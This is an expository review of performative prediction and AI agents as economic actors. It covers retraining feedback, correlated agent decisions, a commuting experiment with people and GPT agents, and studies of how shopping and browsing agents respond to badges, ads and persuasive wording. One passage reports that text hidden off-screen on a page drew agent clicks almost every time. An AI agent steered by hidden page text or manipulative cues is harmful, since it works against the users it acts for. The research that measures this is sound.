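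*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a different way to damp self-fulfilling feedback, which is to add a penalty, δ, on large predictions. The penalty divides the multiplier by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever the strength of the feedback is below 1 + δ. It also distorts the prediction. With δ = 1 and α = 0.7, the museum's forecast would settle at 31, but 63 people would turn up. The distortion follows a known formula, so the museum could undo it and recover 46. A site that only ranks items may not need this correction, because if the feedback is equally strong for every item, the penalty shrinks every score in proportion and leaves the order unchanged.

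In Hardt's model, retraining finds the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction, which he calls the stable signal. If display order drives 90% of a click and item quality 10%, a penalised recommender still ends up ranking by quality. This is encouraging only if the remaining 10% really is quality. When AI agents produce many of the clicks, their habits are also independent of the ranking, so a recommender could settle just as firmly on ranking by what agents tend to open.

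Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two consecutive refits. The museum's forecasts of 50, 41 and 51.62 change by −9 and then by +10.62, and the ratio of the second change to the first is −1.18, which equals s. He warns that the method fails when the response changes over time, which is likely with agents. If α rose from 0.70 to 0.75 between the two refits, the third forecast would be 48.75 and the estimate of s would be −0.86. The museum would wrongly conclude that ordinary retraining was safe, because s would have moved from −1.18 to −1.25.

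Another remedy is to refit to all the data collected so far, not just the latest batch. For strongly convex losses, this is a "no-regret" algorithm, which means that its average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that if a firm takes all the models that a no-regret algorithm produced and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have done better on the resulting data. The result requires no assumption about how people or agents respond. In the example where the forecast flipped between 0 and 1, refitting to the whole history brings it close to one half, which is also the optimal forecast.

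The museum's forecast would settle in the same way, because each new day counts for less in a longer average. But a long average adapts slowly when the population changes. Suppose the museum had averaged 1,000 days on which people did all the planning, so that its forecast was 83, and α then jumped to 0.7. Two visitors would arrive the next day, and the forecast would fall by less than a tenth of a visitor. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee would still hold in the long run, but the forecast would take a very long time to adjust.

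Replacing a model is often the limiting step. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) note that a large platform might manage only a few dozen replacements a year. They give a method that finds a stable mixture in roughly d × log(1/error) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and "error" is how far from stable the result may be. In the worst case, when the firm wants high accuracy, hardly any method could use fewer. This is feasible for a forecast with ten parameters, but not for a recommender with millions unless the firm adjusts only a few of them.

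### Where the assumptions fail

The convergence theorem requires outcomes to change smoothly as the model changes. Farina and Perdomo stress in both papers that outcomes often don't. Their example is Wisconsin's schools, which give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the real chance jumps at the cutoff. Shopping agents may well produce similar jumps, since owners often set a limit, such as $120 for shoes. Sales fall gradually as the price rises if these limits vary widely, but if many owners accept the same limit suggested by their assistant, sales drop all at once when the price crosses it.

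Even when the response is smooth, strong feedback makes a single stable model hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result that, once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, this problem is in the same class as finding a Nash equilibrium, which has no known efficient general method. The museum avoids this difficulty because it has only one number to find.

Another assumption is that only one model changes at a time. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies many firms whose models retrain together. Its reflexivity matrix records, in row i and column j, how far a change in firm j's model can move firm i's best model. The matrix's spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it passes through the whole network. If it is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable outcome for all the firms. Above 1, this is not guaranteed, and the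 researchers constructed cases in which every method that relies only on a firm's own information keeps accumulating losses over a long period.

Suppose two travel apps each forecast arrivals at the museum, and arrivals are 100 − 0.7θ₁ − 0.7θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two forecasts. If either app ran an experiment while the other kept its forecast fixed, it would measure an effect of −0.7 and wrongly conclude that retraining was safe. When both refit every night from the same starting forecast, the multiplier is −1.4, so the swings grow. Mahrous and Di Pietro also describe Piliouras and Yu's earlier proof that several learners can go from stability to chaos as they update more aggressively.

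The distribution map also depends only on the current model, so, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. Real visitors who have found the galleries packed on a day forecast to be quiet may stop believing the forecast, and s would then shrink towards zero.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study an AI system that engineers retrain on its users' behaviour while the users adapt to it. Even when both sides have the same goal, every version of their model has some chance of settling on an inferior outcome, because the system never tries the alternatives. In some versions, it ends up worse than it began.

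A firm rarely knows its own ε, because the definition covers every pair of models the firm might use, including many it will never try. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) bounds the error using the share of the population that reacts to predictions at all, which is easier to picture. That share is not the same as α, since some people react and some agents may not.

### Telling self-caused change from other change

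When a model's accuracy falls, its engineers need to know whether the model caused the drop. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, separate external shifts, which would have happened anyway, from internal shifts, which the model's predictions cause. AI agents can cause both at once. For any one shop, growth in α is mostly an external shift, while the agents' reaction to the shop's prices is an internal one.

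Ordinary monitoring can miss either kind. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) shows in simulations that accuracy can fall while the distribution of inputs stays the same, so a monitor that tracks only inputs would miss the drop. A monitor that tracks only errors can miss self-fulfilling feedback, which can make a model more accurate even as the data shift. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested such a monitor in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* and found that it never detected this feedback reliably.

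One method for detecting whether predictions change behaviour resembles an experiment. For some of the cases, the operator replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary alternating pattern, like the squares of a checkerboard. If cases become more common wherever the pattern gives a particular prediction, the predictions are causing the change. In simulations without any feedback, the method raised false alarms in at most 20% of runs. It also worked on loan and water-quality records to which the researchers had added artificial feedback. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent, and nobody has yet tried it on real feedback. It also requires deliberate mistakes, so a payment company would have to approve some payments that looked fraudulent and refuse some that did not.

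### Agents that err together

All the results so far concern agents that react to a forecast. Agents can also harm a forecast without reading it, simply by being alike. Suppose n customers each make a decision with variance σ², and every pair of decisions has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n) ρ].

The first term comes from each customer's own variation and shrinks as n grows. The second comes from pairs of customers and barely changes. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0, the standard deviation of the average is 0.032σ. With ρ = 0.1 it is 0.318σ, which is about ten times as large and about the same as for ten independent customers.

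Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, each with a 20% chance of buying a pair of shoes. It expects to sell 200 pairs whether or not the customers' choices are correlated. If the choices are independent, the standard deviation is about 13 pairs, and the shop needs 225 pairs to cover sales up to two standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between any two customers is 0.1, the standard deviation is 127 and the shop needs 454 pairs. The forecast of average sales is still right, but the margin of error the shop learned from its human customers is far too small.

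In a mixed population where agents make a share α of all decisions and only their decisions are correlated, the second term of the formula becomes α(α − 1/n)ρ. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the correlation makes the standard deviation of the average 12% higher for 1,000 customers and about five times as high for 100,000. Large firms are affected most because the independent errors in their averages used to cancel out almost completely. The effect is still negligible at the share in the 2026 holiday data, where agents made one decision in 2,000, since the standard deviation rises by about 1% even with a million customers.

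Economists and computer scientists study this as algorithmic monoculture, in which a population's decisions come from the same few models. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the founding result, which Kleinberg and Raghavan published in 2021. When many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, everyone can end up worse off, even if it is better than any alternative they have, because its errors affect them all at once. Bommasani and colleagues later documented a related pattern in practice, in which models deployed separately by different organisations give the same people the same decision. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) connects that pattern to shared components, such as a common language model underneath several products.

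Not everyone accepts that monoculture is harmful. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against relying on the comparison with single-crop farming. Its analysis focuses on hiring and casts doubt on the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work altogether. That objection is about fairness to individuals and does not affect the variance formula, which holds whether the shared decisions are good or bad.

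The key quantity is therefore ρ, and the evidence on it is mixed. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* reports an experiment with coordination games in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, while people learned to choose differently. But *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites a bargaining study that found AI-mediated negotiations no more uniform than human ones. In the freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, the language models' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. For example, when a popular carrier fills up or raises its price, the next agent has a reason to choose another.

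Market shares roughly indicate how many pairs of agents might be correlated. Muse has a 53% share of agent orders on Forter's network, so both agents would be Muse in about 28% of pairs. If agents resembled only others from the same provider, ρ across all agents would be at least 0.28 times the correlation within Muse. A correlation of 0.36 within Muse would then be enough to produce the ρ of 0.1 in the example.

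### The response that theory leaves open

ε_A and ρ can't be derived algebraically. The museum's threshold of 0.57 follows from the invented value of −1.6 for agents, and with −0.9 there would be no threshold.

Agents are easier to study than people in one respect. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that older models of how behaviour spreads had to assume how each person responds to others, whereas researchers can measure this directly for a language model. An agent with the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a crowd, while people may behave differently in a laboratory than they do outside it. In one such test, people and AI agents choose between two roads. Researchers can also use simulated wealth managers to study ρ.

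The advantage is smaller for a deployed shopping agent. Its prompt includes its owner's wishes and whatever pages it has just read, so a shop can't reproduce the prompt exactly. The response may also depend on the size of the group. The same study cites experiments in which language models followed a majority less strongly as the group grew, but the mixed-population bound treats ε_A as a constant.

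Lucas's critique applies to these measurements as well. A shop that measures how agents respond to its prices is measuring one version of one assistant. When the provider releases a new version, the response can change for all the provider's customers on the same day, even if the shop's policy and what the customers want stay the same. To keep relying on the measurement, the shop would have to repeat it after every major release, and it may not know when one has happened.

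## An experiment with people and AI agents sharing two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used a commuting game to measure how strongly AI agents react to a message and how similar their reactions are. They ran it with agents alone, with people alone and with both in the same group. The description of how people behave among people did not hold in the mixed groups, even though the people were real and read the same message.

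### Fifty agents and four messages

Each day, N commuters choose between two identical roads. If n of them choose a road, it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. Everyone travels for 60 minutes when the split is even, but if almost everyone takes one road, that road takes almost 100. The average time is 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes, where p is the share of commuters on one of the roads. The imbalance is the distance between p and ½, from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when everyone takes the same road.

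The agents were 50 separate copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off. Every day each copy received the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the past five days, and a traffic message. The copies could not see each other's choices or communicate. Ezaki and colleagues tried four messages, with ten runs of 60 days for each.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same game with a multinomial logit, a standard route-choice model. Its simulated drivers learn each road's travel time from experience and usually pick the road that seems faster. The researchers chose the model's settings in advance and did not fit them to human data.

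| Daily message | AI agents' average time (minutes) | Agents changing road each day | Route-choice model's average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 61 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 66% | 91 |
| Tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 71% | 64 |
| Tip plus a warning | 95 | 7% | 64 |

The route-choice model was right only for the plain tip. Its predictions were more than 30 minutes too low when there was no message and when the tip came with a warning, and about 20 minutes too high when the message gave yesterday's times. The model treats the tip with and without the warning as the same input because it has no variable for what the warning means.

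Without a message, the agents moved together. One run began with a random split of 21 to 29, which became 29 to 21 the next day. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 on one road. From then on, nearly all of them changed roads every morning. The plain tip worked best, at 64 minutes, which is close to the 60.8 that 50 people tossing coins would average.

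### Why the warning defeated itself

The warning was one sentence added to the tip. It said that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. About 96% of the agents then used the other road, so the recommended road did not become congested, but the average time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. The next day the recommended road was still the emptier one, so the agents received the same tip and warning and avoided that road again. In the run whose explanations the researchers classified, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road.

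The program that wrote the messages added the same warning however wrong it had been the day before, so nothing in the set-up corrected the forecast. The agents' own experience did not correct it either. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that moved alone would be the fourth on the empty road and would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. None of the ten groups left the crowded road, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. In a version with 20 agents, an agent that had just had a slow trip changed roads 3% of the time. The few that had a fast trip all went back to the crowded road the next day. Showing every agent yesterday's travel times along with the warning only brought the average down to 86 minutes.

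Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. About 70% of agents that saw only yesterday's times chose the emptier road, against 4% of those that saw the warning. If these rates held, warning 30% of the agents would split them evenly between the roads. In groups of 20, the average travel time was 65 minutes when five agents received the warning, 71 when none did and 95 when all did.

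Replacing a bad message can cause new problems. On day 31 of five runs, the researchers replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times. Between 96% and 100% of the agents immediately chose the road that had been almost empty, so it became as crowded as the other had been. The average travel time settled at around 70 minutes over the following days.

### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had them play for 40 days in twelve groups of 20. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £2 for short travel times. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the tip with the warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Both averages are about what would be expected if all 20 people chose their road by tossing a coin. Groups of 20 agents averaged 73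 minutes when shown the previous day's times and 96 minutes when shown the tip with the warning.

The people had lasting habits rather than choosing at random. Some took the recommended road almost every day and others almost never did. Under the warning, the correlation between how often a person took it in the first half of the game and in the second was 0.81. The habits roughly cancelled out, so people took the recommended road 51% of the time overall. Among the agents, 98 out of 100 took it less than 10% of the time. Varied habits are a plausible reason the human groups stayed balanced, since people's errors can then offset one another instead of being correlated, but the experiment does not prove this.

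Other experiments have found the same difference between people and copies of one model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues gave pairs of players an open-ended task, such as naming a city, and paid them for giving different answers. On average over 16 models, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. When players were paid for matching instead, copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies but more often than people.

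*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and models in a game where each player picks a number and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. When the total missed the target, groups of people corrected by about 0.8 units for each unit of error, and groups of models by about 1.4, so the models overshot. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game and left the adjusting to others, which no model ever did. The models were older ones, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the human data came from a 2011 study.

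Agents sometimes behave more like people. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, had 20 agents play a game about a bar that is pleasant only when at most 60% of them go. The agents did not fully solve the problem, and the researchers judged that they behaved similarly to people.

### Mixed groups

In a simple behaviour model based on the all-human groups, people who read the warning take the recommended road 51% of the time. Ezaki and colleagues tested this model in 24 new groups of 20 players, with 240 new participants. Eight groups contained 5 agents, eight contained 10 and eight contained 15, so agents made up a share α of 25%, 50% or 75% of the players. Every group received the tip with the warning. The participants knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

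If people and agents kept the habits they had shown separately, (5 × 0.51 + 15 × 0.03)/20 = 15% of a group of 5 people and 15 agents would take the recommended road, an imbalance of 0.35.

| Agents among 20 players | Imbalance with fixed habits | Observed imbalance | People taking the recommended road | People's average time | Agents' average time | Group's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
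| 0 | – | 0.09 | 51% | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 65% | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 83% | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 91% | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 0.47 | – | – | 96 | 96 |

The agents behaved as they had on their own, taking the recommended road at most 2% of the time, but the people behaved differently than in all-human groups. In an all-human group, yesterday's emptier road is a poor guide to today's, so neither following nor ignoring the recommendation works for long. With 15 agents, the same road was emptier every day, so a person who tried it had a fast trip and could have another the next day. In the mixed groups, people changed roads 73% of the time after a slow trip and 22% after a fast one. In the all-human groups that saw the warning, the figures were 47% and 43%.

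People also took time to adjust. With 15 agents, 62% of people took the recommended road on days 2 to 5, and 95% did in the last ten days. A model fitted to a mixed group's first week would also soon have been out of date. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports a similar change on simulated roads. People drove repeatedly near an autonomous car that tried to make them slow down. It succeeded at first, but drivers learned to ignore or anticipate it.

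The fixed-habit model failed on real people, even though the rules and the message were the same, because the other players were different. It also overestimated people's average travel time. With 15 agents, it predicted 32 minutes on the recommended road and 88 on the other, so people splitting almost evenly between the two would average about 59 minutes. They averaged 44. The bound on retraining in a mixed population assumed that people's responses do not depend on the number of agents, but in this experiment they did.

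In this game, the change in people's behaviour made the groups more stable. With ten agents, the group's average time was 61.9 minutes, almost the same as in the all-human groups. A road authority that tracked only the average would have missed that people had gone from taking the recommended road half the time to taking it five times out of six. People can offset the agents completely only while agents make up at most half of the group. Above that, if all the agents take one road, the imbalance is at least α − ½, where α is the agents' share of the group. With 15 agents, this minimum is 0.25. The agents occasionally strayed, which lowered the minimum to 0.238, and the observed imbalance was 0.259.

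The agents lost time because they behaved alike. Their average travel time rose from 61 minutes with five agents to 80 with fifteen. No agent in any mixed group averaged under 60 minutes, while 129 of the 240 people did. If the same happened on real roads, people who delegated their driving decisions would have longer trips than those who did not.

Using a stronger model doesn't solve this problem. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly pick one of two sides, with the less popular side winning. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Suppose each weaker agent picks the popular side with probability ½ + c, and each stronger agent spots this and picks the other side with probability q. The two tendencies cancel when the stronger agents' share of the group reaches 2c/(2c + 2q − 1), which is 25% for c = 0.1 and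 q = 0.8. Above that share, stronger agents that keep to the same rule make their own side the crowded one. In the experiment, a single stronger agent had a small advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the weaker agents. The advantage vanished at a share of about 13%, close to the predicted 14%, but with so few agents the prediction could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%.

### How far the result depends on the model and the game

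Only one model, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, played in the mixed groups, and it was unusually easy to exploit because it kept avoiding the same road. In all-agent groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning cut the share taking the recommended road from about a quarter to 13% for both models. It added only 3 and 5 minutes to their average times, partly because both models already did badly with the plain tip. No run met the researchers' definition of locking onto one road, which required an imbalance of at least 0.25, at most 20% of agents changing roads each day, and the same majority road for ten days in a row. Three Claude runs narrowly missed it, with just under 21% of agents changing roads each day.

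The reasoning setting also had different effects on different models. GPT-5.4 mini no longer locked onto one road when its reasoning was set to low or medium, and its average time under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to 70 and 75 respectively. The newer GPT-6 Luna never locked onto one road with reasoning off, but it did so in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including the five with the plain tip, where it averaged 92 minutes. Changing one setting can therefore make a measurement of agents' responses out of date, just as a new model version can.

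One paraphrase of the warning gave the same result as the original, but another lowered the average to 83 minutes. The agents' prompt also told them to think about how other drivers might react to the same information, while the instructions for people did not. This probably widened the gap between agents and people, because anticipating other drivers kept the agents off the empty road.

This simple game has only two identical roads, and every player learns the day's travel time at once. Real routes differ in length, so people would have stronger reasons to prefer one regardless of what others did, and a crowd of agents might be easier or harder to avoid.

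The statistical evidence is also limited. The researchers arranged the mixed groups in eight blocks, each made up of one group with 5 agents, one with 10 and one with 15. Imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight, which gives p = 0.004 if the blocks are independent. But they recruited several blocks at the same time. Counting blocks recruited together as one leaves four independent units and p = 0.0625, and a stricter grouping leaves two units and p = 0.25, each the lowest value possible with that many units. The researchers also filled the groups that needed the most people first, so people who arrived early were more likely to be grouped with few agents.

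That test concerned imbalance. The change in people's choices was a descriptive finding, but it was large and consistent. People took the recommended road at least 61% of the time in each of the 24 mixed groups and at most 53% of the time in each of the 12 all-human groups.

### Responding to the label or to the behaviour

People in the mixed groups might have changed their behaviour simply because they knew that AI players were present. Knowing this changed how people played in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), where 72 students guessed a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for the guess closest to two thirds of the average of three players. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Many of those who lowered their guess to zero expected the models to reason well. The students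 learned only at the end that both models had guessed 50, so their beliefs about AI had changed their play without any feedback.

Being told about AI players cannot explain most of the change in people's road choices. Everyone in the mixed groups received the same information about AI players, yet people took the recommended road far more often with 15 agents than with 5. They had little idea how many agents they faced, guessing 63%, 67% and 69% on average when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%. Their own travel times were enough to show them which road was faster, though some may also have worked out what the agents were doing.

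In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found that labelling a bot as human or AI made no detectable difference to people's contributions when they saw only the group's total. The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one scripted bot, which the researchers described to some groups as human and to others as AI. Each player decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared fund. Contributions followed what the group and the player had given in the previous round, and the label changed them by less than 5 tokens. Drivers on a busy road similarly see the traffic but not who chose each route.

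### When it pays to be alike

The road game rewards people for avoiding the agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied a game that instead rewards players for matching each other. Groups of 24 described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds, and in each round players earned more the closer their sentence was to a random partner's. The researchers varied the share of agents in each group from 0 to 75% and measured how similar the final descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

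The similarity of players' wording was 0.70 without agents. It rose by 8% when agents made up an eighth of the group, fell by 23% at a third and by 15% at half, and recovered to 0.73 at three quarters. When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. The shared description in the group with the most agents listed triangles and squares, while a group with few agents described a sitting rabbit. People in the group with the most agents also agreed less with the final description, although the players' wording had converged.

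There was only one group at each agent share, so some of the rise and fall may come from who happened to be in each group. The pattern also depended on the agents' model. When the researchers replaced it with a weaker one at a share of one third, similarity returned to 0.73.

Group performance changed differently in the two experiments as the share of agents grew. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI, predicts an inverted U, with performance rising and then falling as the share grows. The road game fits this only loosely, since the average time fell by just half a minute with five agents before it rose, and the all-human groups played two weeks earlier. In the description game, performance fell, rose and fell again. In both experiments, people changed their behaviour in the direction that benefited them, away from the agents on the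 roads and towards them in the descriptions, so forecasts based on all-human groups would have been wrong in each case.

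## Experiments on how AI agents shop and respond to ads

In the road game, adding one sentence led AI agents and people to choose different roads. A shop's page contains many such signals, including prices, star ratings, badges, ads and the order of the products. Retailers have measured people's responses to these signals for years, and researchers have begun to measure agents' responses, mostly on mock websites where they can change one signal at a time.

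### A mock shop with random labels

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a shop page that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request, such as to find a good mousepad for someone with no particular requirements, and had to put one product in the cart. The shop sold eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. The main tests, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

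For each trial, the researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly altered their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly attached "Sponsored" labels, "Overall Pick" labels (the platform's own recommendation) and notes that only a few items remained. Because the labels were assigned at random, any change in how often an agent picked a labelled product was an effect of the label.

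To separate the effects, they fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of consumer choice. Each product j gets a score U_j, which adds up the contributions of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, and the chance that the agent chooses it is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (the sum of exp(U) over all eight products).

The table applies the fitted effects to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. A feature that adds β to a product's score multiplies the odds that the agent chooses it by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick badge adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. This raises the odds from 0.111 (a 10% chance) to 0.32 (a 24% chance).

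| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the second row to the first | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains the "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Gains the "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Gains "Overall Pick" in a plain text list | 58% | 56% | 73% |
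| Gains "Sponsored" in a plain text list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |

The last two rows come from a version where the agent read a text list of the products, as it might if it dealt directly with a shop's server. Labels had larger effects in this version, except that the sponsored label's effect on Gemini was too small to distinguish from zero.

The three models agreed on the direction of most effects but favoured different positions. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a product less often there than in the rightmost column. In the text list, Claude was seven times as likely to choose a product in first place as in last, and Gemini favoured third place. A shop therefore has no single best slot to sell to advertisers. An ad can still be worth buying because it can move a product into the top row, and for Claude and GPT-4.1 that gain is far larger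 than the loss from the sponsored label.

### How far people respond the same way

The price coefficients ran from −1.6 to −2.2, so a 1% price rise reduces the sales of a product with a small market share by roughly 2%. The researchers judged this broadly similar to estimates for people buying individual brands. Ranking and platform badges are also known to shift human demand in the same direction as the agents' demand. A demand model fitted to people would thus get most of the signs right for these agents. The size of its errors is harder to estimate, because nobody tested people in the same mock shop. No single correction would suit all the AI models, because they differ so much. The Overall Pick badge, for example, offsets a 65% higher price with GPT-4.1 and a 138% higher price with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

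A product's position in a list has a similar effect on people and AI agents, but probably for different reasons. Click models correct for people's limited attention. An agent that receives eight products as text has all of them in its input, so limited attention cannot explain why their order still strongly affects its choice.

Sellers can also add persuasive wording to a listing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave language models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added one sentence to one of them, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials, six kinds of wording won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so those choices alone could not distinguish their strength, but the price increases needed to offset them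 ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Claims of scarcity helped a product in this test, whereas the scarcity label in the mock shop had a slightly negative effect or none. The designs may explain the difference. When two products are matched, a model has little else to base its choice on, so any extra sentence can decide it, while eight products with different prices and ratings give it better reasons to choose. Most of the models that Buecheler and colleagues used were also older, including GPT-4o.

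### When an update changes the bestseller

During the mock-shop study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers reran part of the experiment with the same catalogue. The most popular brands of office lamp and toilet paper both changed. One fitness watch and one washing machine each lost about 25 points of market share. The new version preferred products in the top row, which the preview version had slightly avoided.

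Results can also shift without an announced change of version. The researchers repeated their August tests unchanged in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same estimates, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash the top row's effect on the odds grew from a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 under the same model name.

To a shop, a model update at one AI company looks like a sudden change in customers' taste. If agents running one model make a share α of purchases, and an update moves a product's share among them by 25 percentage points, the product's total share moves by 25α points. With α at 20%, that is five points, enough to cause a shortage or a surplus of stock. At the 2026 Black Friday rate of one order in 6,150, it is 0.004 points, which is too small to notice.

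Model updates remove some errors. When eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one 64% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 0.5% of the time. In some of the failures, the model gave a reason, such as that the lower price might be a display error. Preferences among products with no clearly best choice have not steadily improved in this way, and there is less reason to expect them to. In a later version of the study with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Besbes and colleagues again found that sponsored labels lowered the chance of selection, that platform promotion raised it, and that position effects differed by model. Even those models were about a year old by December 2026.

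Sellers will adapt too. Researchers gave an AI model one product's details and its rivals' sales, and asked it to rewrite the product's title without inventing features. Market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the buying. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same mousepad gained only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. A forecaster who tracked only prices and reviews could not have explained the mousepad's jump in sales.

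### Banners, buttons and scrolling

Two 2025 studies from the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria let agents browse whole sites that carried ads. In *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a hotel-booking site, gave agents ten tasks, such as booking a romantic holiday, and ran each task ten times. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash browsed the site through Browser Use, a program that feeds a page's code to a language model, while OpenAI's Operator worked from screenshots.

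The agents clicked ads often. In 100 runs per agent, GPT-4o and Claude each clicked the text banner 59 times, Operator 47 times and Gemini 29 times. When the researchers put the banner's text inside an image, Claude's banner clicks fell to 27 and GPT-4o's to 18, while Gemini's rose to 47. GPT-4o's clicks on sponsored listings also rose, from 12 to 44. Price outweighed the ads when the task asked for a cheap holiday, and the agents chose the €139 hotel in at least 90% of those runs.

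GPT-4o clicked the text banner 59 times, and 56 of those clicks ended in a booking, because its task was to book a hotel and the banner offered one. A firm that used people's ratio of clicks to bookings would expect far fewer. GPT-4o and Operator also proposed only four different hotels in their 100 runs, and this kind of agreement makes agents' demand shift at the same time.

Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) got very different results from the same models in a follow-up study, *Machine-Readable Ads*. They copied the site of an Austrian newspaper, the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, and asked agents to subscribe, look for coupons or summarise the sports news. To subscribe, agents used a strip at the bottom of the screen or a link in the header, and never clicked the vertical banners at the side, which led to the same place.

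Whether agents clicked the side banners depended mostly on the page's code. The banners were images inside links. Adding the words "Order Now" to the image itself changed nothing, but a real button laid over the image brought clicks in seven of ten runs for Claude and GPT-4o and five of ten for Gemini, always on the left banner. Text placed off-screen, where a reader would never see it, brought 29 clicks in 30 runs. Two pages that look identical to a person can therefore get no clicks from agents or a click almost every time, and a click model that uses only the ad's picture and position could not explain the difference. Operator kept to the header link throughout.

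The agents often missed offers that were not immediately visible. None of them reported a combined digital and print offer that the researchers placed one screen below the top. When the prompt included an instruction to search for discount codes, Claude found the offer in eight of ten runs, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. With a coupon ten pages down an endless feed, Claude scrolled 2.5 times on average, and Gemini and GPT-4o less than once. The agents also missed a code that appeared for two seconds in a 12-second video, except for GPT-4o, which caught it by chance in one of ten runs. Claude read the third slide of a rotating ad every time, but only because it worked slowly enough for the slide to appear, while Operator used the ad's arrows.

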